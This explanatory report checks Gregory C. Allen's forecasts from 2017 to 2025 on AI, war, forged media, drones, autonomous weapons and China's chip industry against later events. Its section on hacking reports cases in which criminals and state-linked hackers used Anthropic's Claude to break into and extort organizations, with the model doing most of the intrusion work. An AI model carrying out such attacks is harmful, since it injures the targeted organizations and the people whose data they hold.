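# Gregory C. Allen's forecasts on AI and national security, 2017–2025

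## Allen's career and how his claims can be scored

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst of artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Since 2017 he has written about how AI may change war and intelligence work, China's AI industry, and the US rules that restrict sales of advanced computer chips to China. The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry* (2023) called him one of the most influential analysts in Washington on the chip rules. Many of his claims concern public events or named companies, so a reader in December 2026 can compare them with what happened. Comparing them fairly takes some care, because he wrote in several roles and much of what looks like prediction in his work is not.

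### Career

Allen came to the subject partly from industry. The biography on CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen* page lists jobs at the space company Blue Origin, Samsung, the robot maker iRobot and the consultancy Avascent, and a role in the White House science office. He holds a joint degree in public policy and business from Harvard, whose Belfer Center published his first widely read work, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, in July 2017. He and Taniel Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, then head of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The paper compares AI with four earlier technologies (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech) and makes 11 recommendations to the government.

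That same month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced Allen as a new adjunct fellow. On five trips to China in 2018 and 2019, he met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. His main publication for CNAS, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, appeared in February 2019.

Allen then went into government, joining the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. Stevens (2019) announced the move for CNAS in September 2019, in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*. *Understanding AI Technology* (Allen, 2020), the main document from these years, is a primer for officers and managers without technical training. He wrote it as chief of strategy and communications and later became director of strategy and policy. In *China's Pursuit of Defense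 Technologies*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Allen (2023) said he had spent three years at the JAIC. That is a little longer than the September 2019 announcement implies, but The Org's *Gregory Allen* profile lists a start date of February 2019, which would explain the gap. His duties included advising senior officials, taking part in interagency policymaking on China's AI sector, and presenting for the Pentagon at talks with the Chinese military in 2021.

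In April 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, to direct its AI Governance Project (CSIS, 2022). Six months later he published his best-known paper on export controls, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A $5 million gift from a trustee paid for a new Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS, with Allen as founding director (CSIS, 2023). Aalok Mehta took over that post in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). Allen was a senior advisor by December 2, when he delivered his testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, to a Senate subcommittee (Allen, 2025). In April 2026 he announced that he was leaving CSIS. He now runs Decision Tree Research, a firm he founded, where he writes the newsletter *Decision Tree* and hosts *The AI Power Podcast*.

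### Chips and the rules on selling them

Much of Allen's work since 2022 depends on a few facts about how companies make chips and how governments restrict their sale. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of similar calculations at the same time. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for video games. In his 2020 primer, Allen estimated that GPUs cut training time by a factor of 10 to 20 for many kinds of machine learning. Often one company designs a chip and another manufactures it. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Ascend 910, a 2019 AI chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it. China's most advanced processor manufacturer is SMIC. Manufacturers call each generation of their technology a process node and name it in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes; the Ascend 910 was a 7 nm chip. To reach a new node,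 a factory needs chipmaking equipment that only a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan can supply. The machines also need spare parts and visiting engineers for years after the sale, so a government that allowed the sale can still slow the factory by stopping that support.

Export controls restrict either the product or the customer. Under a license rule, sellers must ask the US Commerce Department for permission before selling a product above a set performance level to a given country. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the October 2022 limits covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips below either limit remained legal to sell. Officials told sellers that license applications would meet "a presumption of denial", which made the license requirement a ban in practice.

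The Entity List instead names organizations, and suppliers need a license to send them US technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. This allowed an updated listing in 2020 to cut Huawei off, for a time, from TSMC, a company in Taiwan. Because the list relies on names, organizations can evade it by changing theirs. Allen noted in 2022 that a Chinese organization can switch to a new shell company in days or weeks.

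### What counts as a forecast

Allen's October 2022 paper mixes several kinds of claim, sometimes about the same company. One concerns Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. Allen wrote that readers should "not be surprised if Cambricon" and every other significant Chinese chip designer joined the list "in the near future". This is a forecast that Allen makes in his own voice about a public event, and anyone can look up whether it happened.

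A few pages later, Allen writes of the same companies that "All Chinese AI Chip design organizations need to go on the Entity List". This is a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it can't be scored as right or wrong by whether the government followed it. If the government did, Allen may have persuaded officials, or they may have had the same idea on their own.

The paper's harshest language is in a third category, statements of intent. Allen described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill" and wrote that the government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. Such claims are true if officials wanted that result, and the evidence is in how they wrote the rules and what they said about them. If SMIC thrived, that would show that the attempt failed, but not that officials never made it. Readers can easily confuse intent with effect, especially since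 the same pages call the restrictions "a devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, a claim about effects that production data can count against.

He also presents scenarios, which are possible futures he wants officials to prepare for, without saying they will happen. In one, he wrote, "Imagine if several Chinese cloud computing giants purchased 10 percent more AI chips" than their data centers abroad needed and then smuggled the surplus into China.

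Scenarios matter most for the 2017 Harvard study, where Allen and Chan wrote that their military scenarios "are not meant as firm predictions". It seems right to take them at their word and count a scenario neither as an error if it never happened nor as a correct forecast if it did. Analysts do pick scenarios they find plausible, and officials read them that way, but "plausible" can mean anything from a 5 percent chance to a 95 percent one, so a scorer who chose a number would be grading their own guess. A scorer can still usefully record whether something like the scenario took place, without counting it as a correct forecast. The disclaimer does not cover the whole study. Allen and Chan's statement in the Belfer Center summary that AI-made forgeries "will challenge the basis of trust across many institutions" is a forecast, and it can be right or wrong.

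When Allen quotes other people's predictions, this report records them as reported forecasts and does not count them as his own. In his 2023 testimony, for example, he quoted Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese defense company NORINCO, who told a conference in 2018, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." Zeng also expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. Allen was in the audience and wrote down the interpreters' words. He also judged that Zeng's comments fit China's weapons programs, and this report counts that judgment as his own claim.

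A sentence's wording usually shows which kind of claim it makes. "Will" and "likely" signal a forecast. "May" and "could" are harder to classify, because the statement that a technology may spread is compatible with either outcome. It is sensible to treat such statements as scenarios unless Allen makes a stronger claim in the surrounding text.

### Labels, and why there is no score

Forecasts can then take one of five labels:

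- Borne out: the event happened, within the time Allen gave if he gave one.
- Partly borne out: one part of the claim came true and another did not, or the event came late or on a much smaller scale.
- Not borne out: the deadline passed without the event, or the opposite happened.
- Not yet due: the deadline falls after December 2026.
- Cannot be scored: no available evidence could settle the claim, or it was never a forecast.

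Statements of intent can take the same labels, but only on evidence about what the government wanted.

Scoring the Cambricon sentence takes judgment. If Cambricon had joined the list while other large designers stayed off it, the fair label would be "partly borne out." The phrase "in the near future" is looser. One reader might allow six months and another three years, so where the label depends on that choice, the scorer should state the period used. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened without a policy, cannot be scored because nobody can observe the outcome, though evidence can make them more or less believable. In his 2025 testimony, for example, Allen said that if the United States had not blocked advanced chip exports, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would build the first cluster of a million AI chips.

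The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events occur. If a weather service announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. The test needs enough forecasts at each probability level to make the comparison. Allen forecasts in words like "likely", so his calibration can't be measured unless the scorer invents the numbers.

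When a reader has to invent a probability for one of Allen's claims, the choice affects the claim's Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. For a single claim the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. If Allen calls an event "likely", one reader might take this to mean 0.6 and another 0.9.

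| Reading of "likely" | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| p = 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Averaging over many claims does not remove the problem. If seven of ten "likely" events happen, the cautious reading gives a mean of 0.22 and the bold one gives 0.25, the same score as answering 0.5 to every question. If nine of ten happen, the means are 0.18 and 0.09, so the bold reading looks twice as good. The two readings tie when three quarters of the events happen. The same record could therefore make Allen look skilled or no better than chance, depending on the probability he meant by "likely", which he never wrote down.

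The labels avoid this false precision, but they don't reflect how hard a claim was to get right. In 2022 Allen wrote that "China is not going to give up" on making its own chips. Hardly anyone thought it would, so a "borne out" label for that claim is weak evidence of his foresight. A claim that most specialists disputed at the time would deserve more weight.

### Two limits

Anyone who picks out Allen's claims in 2026 already knows how most of them turned out, and tends to remember the striking hits and embarrassing misses and overlook the many dull claims that were roughly right. A stricter method would list every forecast in a document before checking any of them. Without that, the share of claims with a given label is not a hit rate, and it is not a sound basis for estimating how reliable Allen's next forecast will be.

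The other limit is that Allen took part in policymaking on China's AI sector while at the Pentagon. He left about six months before the October 2022 controls came out, however, and his work there does not show that he drafted them. Still, officials read him. His speaker's biography in SEMICON Taiwan's *Silicon Security in the New Era of AI* quotes The Economist as placing his reports of 2022 and 2024 "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". The biography is promotional, but the description is consistent with his repeated appearances before Congress.

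This kind of influence makes Allen's forecasts harder to score. He forecast that Cambricon would join the Entity List and, in the same paper, urged the government to put it there, so officials who listened to him could make his forecast come true. His warnings about smuggling have the opposite problem. In 2023 he asked for another $44.6 million a year for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls. If the government had provided the money and that had stopped the smuggling, his warning would have looked mistaken.

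He also has a stake in whether the export controls are judged a success. He called the 2022 policy "astutely targeted", argued on CSIS's podcast against letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and told the Senate in 2025 that the controls, though flawed in execution, had contributed significantly to the US lead in AI. He also warned the senators against relying on "cursory anecdotal evidence" about what would have happened without the controls. That warning applies to his own account too, and the evidence that deserves the most weight comes from people who haven't argued for or against the controls.

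## Claims about war, hacking and forged media, checked against events

In their 2017 study, Allen and Chan argued that AI could matter as much for national security as nuclear weapons or any of the other three technologies they compared it with. They expected it to affect military, information and economic superiority. Cheaper and more capable machines would change who can afford which weapons. Software would sort more intelligence than analysts could read and would fabricate convincing evidence. Automation might set off a new industrial revolution, in which a small country with a lead in AI could become more powerful than a larger one.

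The comparison with nuclear weapons cannot be scored because it is a claim about what "could" happen, with no date or agreed measure. The narrower claims underlying it are easier to check.

### Forged media

Allen and Chan forecast that amateurs would "in the near future" be able to make photorealistic forgeries at scale. Part of this came true quickly. In December 2017, five months after the study appeared, the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was swapping celebrities' faces into pornographic videos with free software, though the results were crude and making them took some skill.

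By the autumn of 2025, making a realistic fake video took almost no skill. OpenAI's Sora app turned a typed sentence into a realistic video with matching sound, and OpenAI reported a million downloads in under five days. NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims, and it produced them for 16. People are also poor at spotting fakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56 percent, statistically no better than guessing.

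The capability forecast came true if "near future" can mean eight years. By 2022, five years after the forecast, there were convincing still images and cloned voices, but not convincing video.

The social forecast was that such forgeries would "challenge the basis of trust across many institutions". They have challenged some. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. Companies can no longer treat a colleague's face on a screen as proof of identity as safely as they could in 2017.

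The evidence for a general loss of trust is weaker, so the forecast seems partly borne out. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories found that 40 percent of people trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years, though 58 percent worried about telling true from false online. Forgeries might also erode trust by letting politicians dismiss evidence of real scandals as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. It won back some support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but it largely failed against video. The result may not hold now, because the experiments took place before anyone could make realistic video by typing a sentence.

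### Hacking

Allen and Chan's main claim about hacking in the study was that once software could do the work of expert hackers, anyone could copy it, and attackers would be limited by money rather than expert labor. The most serious intrusions, known as advanced persistent threats, need a skilled team that breaks into a network, stays hidden for months and adapts to what it finds. Few people have these skills, and training more takes years.

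Cases from 2025 fit this mechanism fairly well. In August Anthropic described a single criminal who had used its Claude model to break into and extort at least 17 organizations, work that would normally take a team. Another criminal with little technical skill had used the model to build ransomware and was offering it for $400 to $1,200. In November the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people picked the targets and stepped in at a handful of decision points.

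Finding software flaws was the part of hacking where experts were scarcest, and automated systems can now do some of it. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest in which such systems searched widely used programs for flaws that the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Defenders can buy the same service, and the contest was meant to help them.

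This forecast is partly borne out, and events are moving toward it. It is not fully borne out because skilled people still designed the operation in the state-linked case.

Allen made a related claim in an online question session, covered in Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change*. He said that states take risks in cyberspace that they would not take physically. He gave the example of Russia, which rarely enters US airspace but often breaks into US networks. The claim described 2017, so it needs no label.

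### Cheap drones against costly platforms

Several of the study's military scenarios involved cheap robots. In one, swarms of inexpensive drones made some costly ships, aircraft and vehicles obsolete. In another, robots made up most of the armed forces. The study included a disclaimer that its scenarios were not firm predictions, so this report does not label them. But the war in Ukraine has come close enough to the first scenario to merit a comparison.

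The prices come from *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a 2025 CSIS event that Allen hosted. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, put the average cost of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through video goggles, at $200 to $1,000. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones, quoted $20,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that can fly 1,500 kilometers or more. Allen said a reasonably accurate missile with that range would have cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars 20 or 25 years earlier. Russia probably began the invasion with about 2,000 drones. In 2024, by Bendett's estimate, Ukraine used about 1.5 million and Russia perhaps as many as 4 million.

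The clearest case of cheap drones destroying expensive machines came on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which around 10 were destroyed. Even on the lower count, Russia lost long-range bombers that it no longer manufactures. At $1,000 each, the top of Bondar's price range, 117 FPV drones would cost $117,000, excluding the trucks and a year and a half of planning.

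Most attacks are less lopsided. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. An army can afford to lose that many at these prices. Watling and Reynolds also estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

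The general claim that cheap drones would threaten costly platforms has therefore proved correct, but AI contributed less than the study's argument implies. People flew most of these drones by remote control, and the drones were cheap mainly because they used commercial motors, cameras and radios. Ukraine's first naval drones, Bondar said, were jet skis and boats packed with explosives, and a Starlink satellite terminal let operators control them from hundreds of kilometers away.

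In a 2017 question session covered by Nextgov, Allen said widely available AI could make prized US technology such as stealth obsolete. He described this as a possibility rather than a forecast. Nothing like this had happened by June 2025, when the United States sent seven B-2 stealth bombers to strike nuclear sites in Iran and all of them returned.

### From the JAIC primer to Ukraine

Allen's 2020 primer for the JAIC contains few forecasts. Most of it explains how machine learning works and how it fails. Allen predicted that older, rule-based software would "see wide use for decades to come", which is a safe forecast and not yet due. He also reported that many researchers expected real-world use of reinforcement learning to grow significantly over the next decade. In this method, a system improves by trial and error instead of studying labeled examples. The decade ends in 2030, but AI companies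 already use reinforcement learning to train their main language models, so this forecast is well on its way to coming true.

The primer matters more for a principle Allen relied on later: a machine learning system does well only if its training data closely match the conditions in which it will work. A classifier trained to recognize vehicles in desert photographs will do worse in a forest.

In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Allen examined press reports that a Russian attack drone, the KUB-BLA, could pick its own targets. He traced them to two press releases from the manufacturer's group. One advertised image recognition for industry and farming and did not mention the KUB-BLA. The other described a targeting method consistent with an operator choosing the target from a video feed. Allen pointed out that training images are easier to get from farm customers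 than from an enemy army, though he noted that the war was giving Russia its best chance yet to photograph NATO equipment in use.

In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Allen wrote that Chinese manufacturers were already selling armed drones "with significant amounts of combat autonomy". His evidence for the capabilities of the drone in question, the Blowfish A2, was a description on the manufacturer's website. The claim may be true, but by the stricter standard he applied in 2022, a sales pitch does not establish it.

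In the 2022 article, Allen also forecast that if the war dragged on, both sides would use more jammers, which would cut the radio links to remote pilots and lead Russia to want more autonomy in its drones. According to DefenseScoop (2022), he made the same point at a conference that year, calling the success of drones in Ukraine only "the first move" and saying countermoves would follow.

The predicted jamming occurred in Ukraine. At the 2025 event, Bondar said that the main purpose of AI on Ukrainian drones was to overcome jamming and false navigation signals. A chip attached to the drone processes the video, helps the pilot recognize a target, and steers the drone over the last stretch if the link fails. Allen did not foresee the cheaper solution of trailing a fiber-optic cable behind the drone. Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometers for these drones. Jammers cannot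 block the signal in the cable, so the pilot does not need an autonomous weapon.

Russia pushed for more autonomy, with modest results. A US Army paper, T2COM (2025), described Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons as "varied, but insufficient" and found that it had mainly used AI on the battlefield to process data. The evidence supports the jamming half of the forecast and partly supports the autonomy half.

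### Autonomous weapons and the attempts to restrain them

Allen and Chan judged in 2017 that preventing wider military use of AI was "likely impossible". Allen explained why in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (Simonite, 2017), saying that "some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible". His example was military aircraft, which the major powers banned in 1899. They let the ban lapse after five years, and aircraft killed on a large scale in the First World War.

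Diplomatic talks have not proved Allen wrong. UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, but the parties did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The 128 parties to the convention governing the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal.

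The 2017 claim has held up so far as a forecast that nobody would stop the spread of military AI. The word "impossible" is harder to support, because governments have not yet tried a binding restriction, and the countries best placed to make one work refused it. The Geneva talks cover only weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, so even a strict treaty would leave most military AI unrestricted, including the systems that sort satellite images.

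Zeng Yi, the NORINCO executive, reportedly expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025. On any ordinary reading, that forecast was wrong. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) described such weapons as "not yet in widespread development". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomy, meaning the pursuit of goals with little supervision in unpredictable conditions, was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Even campaigners against the weapons, cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), say armed drones have struck targets independently only in select instances. Zeng's battlefield with "no people fighting" is even further off. Bondar told Allen that armed ground robots were the least used of Ukraine's ground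 systems because they are hard to keep steady enough to shoot straight.

This report labels Zeng's 2018 prediction that autonomous weapons would become commonplace "not borne out". Applying the Pentagon's definition would not vindicate him, because weapons that meet it were already commonplace when he spoke, so he would have predicted nothing. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles for hours until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it, has met that standard since the late 1980s, and dozens of militaries have missile defenses that work similarly.

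Zeng's date was wrong, but that does not refute Allen's own judgment that these expectations fit China's weapons programs, because Allen's claim was about what China was trying to build.

### What Pentagon policy requires

In 2017, Allen and Chan wrongly stated that Pentagon policy required humans to always be "in the loop" when weapons use lethal force. Allen contradicted this five years later in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He quoted an Army colonel who believed the policy required a person to authorize every engagement, and wrote, "He is simply wrong." He also corrected a four-star general on the same point.

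The policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. An office that wants to build such a weapon must show that an exemption applies or pass a review in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries certify that the weapon meets 11 extra requirements. Allen reported that no office had tried. Some weapons that people assumed were forbidden, such as certain defenses against drones, did not need the review.

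The earlier statement was already wrong when Allen and Chan made it in 2017, because the directive was then almost five years old. Allen corrected it in substance in the 2022 article but did not mention that he had once made the same mistake.

The rest of the 2022 article has held up. Allen reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, thought major revisions were unlikely. The Pentagon issued an update in January 2023, and its core "remains unchanged", according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz's forecast was therefore correct, although he was predicting the work of his own office. Allen had also urged the Pentagon to spell out which weapons were exempt, and Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the update did so. But the officials who revised the directive later complained in War on the Rocks that people still believed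 it prohibited autonomous weapons.

### The pace of progress

Allen and Chan expected rapid progress in AI to continue for "at least another decade". That decade ends in July 2027, so the forecast cannot be fully judged yet, but the record of the past nine years clearly supports it so far. When the study came out, computers had recently beaten the best human players at Go but could not hold a sensible conversation. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

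They were more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what a human mind can. They reported that most researchers assumed it was several decades away, and wrote the study on that basis. This was an accurate account of researchers' opinion. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined answers of 352 researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047.

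The heads of AI companies expect general AI much sooner than the forecast reported in the study. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, and by late 2026 other lab leaders were also talking about a few years rather than decades. They can see unreleased systems, but they also use such expectations to raise money. The date of the reported forecast has not yet arrived. If the lab leaders are right, the forecast will be the study's most consequential wrong assumption, because Allen and Chan built their recommendations around narrower systems.

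The study reported industry forecasts of self-driving cars by 2021, which proved too optimistic. Ford had promised in 2016 to have a fully autonomous car in commercial ride services by 2021. It missed the date, and in October 2022 it wound down Argo AI, the company it was funding to build the technology. The technology did exist by then, since Google's sister company Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but that service covered only a small territory in the Phoenix area and did not come from a carmaker.

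Allen and Chan also forecast that AI would lead governments to consider extraordinary measures. The chip controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 are enough to confirm this. The forecast was easy to fulfill, because a government can consider a measure without adopting it.

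## Claims about China's AI and chip industries, checked against industry data

Allen's February 2019 CNAS report draws on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He attended a diplomatic forum and a military forum in Beijing and an investors' conference in Hong Kong, joined a fact-finding visit to Shenzhen, and met dozens of people. He also used Chinese plans, speeches and studies, especially the government's 2017 AI plan and a Tsinghua University report on the AI industry.

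Such evidence is useful for showing what Chinese leaders believed and wanted, particularly when they admitted weaknesses to each other. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a domestic audience of national legislators that American companies led in AI chips, servers and operating systems.

It is a weaker guide to how good China's technology was. Several of Allen's figures came from SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company that was courting investors at the time. Some people talked to him anonymously, so readers can't check what they said. Allen also cited a Chinese government think tank's paper on AI security that included a summary of his own 2017 study with Chan, so the Chinese documents were not fully independent of American ones.

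### From cheap software to scarce chips

In that 2017 study, Allen and Chan wrote that AI could be inexpensive to develop and that its development has "few if any physical markers." If so, a rival could build advanced AI cheaply and secretly, which is much harder with nuclear weapons. By 2019 Allen's view had changed considerably, and he named the semiconductor industry as the likely focus of national AI competition outside military uses.

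Allen reasoned that AI companies had competed by collecting more data than their rivals, but that data for one task are often useless for another. Hospital records, for example, don't help train a driverless car. Computers can also generate their own data for some tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and was far stronger. Waymo's driverless cars covered 2.5 billion simulated miles in one year, compared with 3 million on real roads. Simulation, self-play and training on very large data sets all need a great deal of compute. Allen concluded that compute was the limit for a growing share of AI work. He credited the researcher Tim Hwang with publishing the claim about chips first.

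This forecast is borne out. Allen called compute "almost certainly the largest single advantage" the United States has over China in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the written version of his 2025 Senate testimony. He has a stake in the claim, but he could quote Chinese executives who agreed. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

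Allen's reasoning for this conclusion was only partly right. Eight days after his report appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages. Over the next few years, demand for chips came largely from bigger language models, which were trained mostly on human writing. Companies later had language models practice on math and programming problems, which is closer to what Allen described. They also needed chips to serve hundreds of millions of users, which was not part of his argument.

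The 2017 position has not held for the most advanced systems. When Allen wrote the CNAS report, SenseTime had a network of 15,000 GPUs, and he inferred that it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. By March 2025, according to his testimony, the largest single AI cluster had more than 200,000 chips. He put the price of a leading chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so 200,000 would cost $5 billion to $12 billion. Sites this large are also easy to see. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the capacity of large data centers from satellite photographs of their cooling equipment.

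The older view still holds for smaller systems. Someone can copy a finished model and run it on a drone with one cheap chip, without leaving anything a satellite could detect.

The Tsinghua report counted 977 top AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in China, thought this gap mattered little. In his view, the important discoveries had been made, and what remained was turning them into products, for which China had plenty of good engineers. Many of the people Allen met disagreed and expected the shortage of top talent to hold China back.

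DeepSeek's success supports Lee on talent. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. But Liang's complaint about chips supports Allen. Both can be right, because a country can have enough engineers but too few chips.

### The five-year forecast

The clearest dated forecast in the CNAS report runs to February 2024. Allen wrote that China's policies would "likely" be enough to give it a defensible competitive advantage "across many AI application markets" and to "at least" narrow the gap with foreign firms in many chip segments, unless the US made a major policy change to increase competitiveness or China had a major economic crisis.

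The applications half of Allen's claim is partly borne out. China did well in a few markets. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), counted 201 export deals for face recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. DJI still dominated consumer drones, and TikTok, whose main attraction is software that picks the next video, had passed a billion monthly users in 2021. But China already had most of these strengths in 2019. DJI, for example, had 74 percent of the consumer drone market when Allen wrote. The largest new market of those five years was for chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, and in February 2024 American companies led it nearly everywhere outside China.

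The chip half set a lower bar, since a gap can narrow and still be large. The results differ by segment:

| Segment | Early 2019 | Early 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory (storage) | YMTC was preparing 64-layer chips while leaders sold chips with more than 90 layers | YMTC had sold 232-layer chips, level with the leaders | Narrowed |
| DRAM (working memory) | No Chinese company in volume production | CXMT was making a type of phone memory that Samsung introduced in 2019 | Narrowed |
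| Advanced processor manufacturing | SMIC was introducing 14 nm, five years after Intel | SMIC was making 7 nm phone chips, five years after TSMC | About the same |
| Phone processor design | Huawei had a 7 nm chip within weeks of Apple | Huawei was at 7 nm and Apple at 3 nm | Widened |

China also made progress in older chips. The research firm TrendForce estimated that China had 29 percent of the world's capacity at 28 nm and older nodes in 2023. In September 2024 Bernstein, an equity research firm that Allen quoted to the Senate, judged that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. This evidence is enough to consider the chip half of the claim confirmed, although China did not close the gap in the most advanced processors.

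The forecast is therefore partly borne out, unless one of the exceptions applies. If one does, the forecast cannot be scored, because Allen did not say what would happen in that case.

The strongest reason to excuse the forecast is the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States and added a 25 percent tax credit. The act was plainly a major policy change to increase competitiveness, but it came three and a half years into the forecast period. By February 6, 2024, the Commerce Department had announced only two preliminary awards, worth about $197 million together. Subsidies at such an early stage can't have done much to the markets Allen was forecasting, so it seems fairer to score the forecast than to excuse it, though a stricter reader could reasonably refuse to score it.

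The October 2022 controls are a worse fit for Allen's exception. They were also a major change, but their purpose was to hold China back, while the exception was about making the United States more competitive. Allen drew the same distinction in his conclusion, writing that US leaders had more powerful tools for improving their own country's competitiveness than for influencing China's. China also did not have a major economic crisis. It had a severe property slump and long pandemic lockdowns, but by official figures its economy grew every year, by 3 percent in 2022 and about 5 percent in 2023.

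### How many of its own chips China makes

Allen also wrote that, according to China's semiconductor industry association, Chinese producers were on track to raise their share of the country's chip consumption from 29 percent in 2014 to 49 percent by the end of 2019. He was repeating a forecast from a January 2018 publication by the accounting firm PwC.

The usual measure does not support the claim. The research firm IC Insights put the value of chips made in China in 2019 at 15.7 percent of the Chinese market, only slightly more than the 15.1 percent in 2014. That figure includes chips made in China by foreign companies such as Samsung, and companies with headquarters in China accounted for only about 6 percent of the market.

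Much of the difference probably comes from what each organization counts. The association's industry total adds the revenues of companies that design, manufacture and package chips, so it can count the same chip more than once, while IC Insights counts finished chips by where they were made. Allen noted that most of the gains were in less advanced products. But a reader who took the 49 percent literally would have thought China was about halfway to self-sufficiency, when it had made almost no progress in five years.

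He also reported that China's second national chip fund would invest 300 billion yuan. The fund opened in October 2019 with about 204 billion.

### AI chips

Allen thought China's prospects were strong in AI chips, "likely stronger" than in semiconductors overall. He reasoned that a chip built only for AI could beat a general-purpose GPU even if it was made on an older process node. He pointed to Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip that Google said was 15 to 30 times faster on AI work than the GPUs of its day. Chinese factories could already manufacture at 28 nm.

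The sales figures now look good for this claim. IDC, a market research firm, counted the AI chips that suppliers shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), the largest suppliers were:

| Supplier | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
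| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

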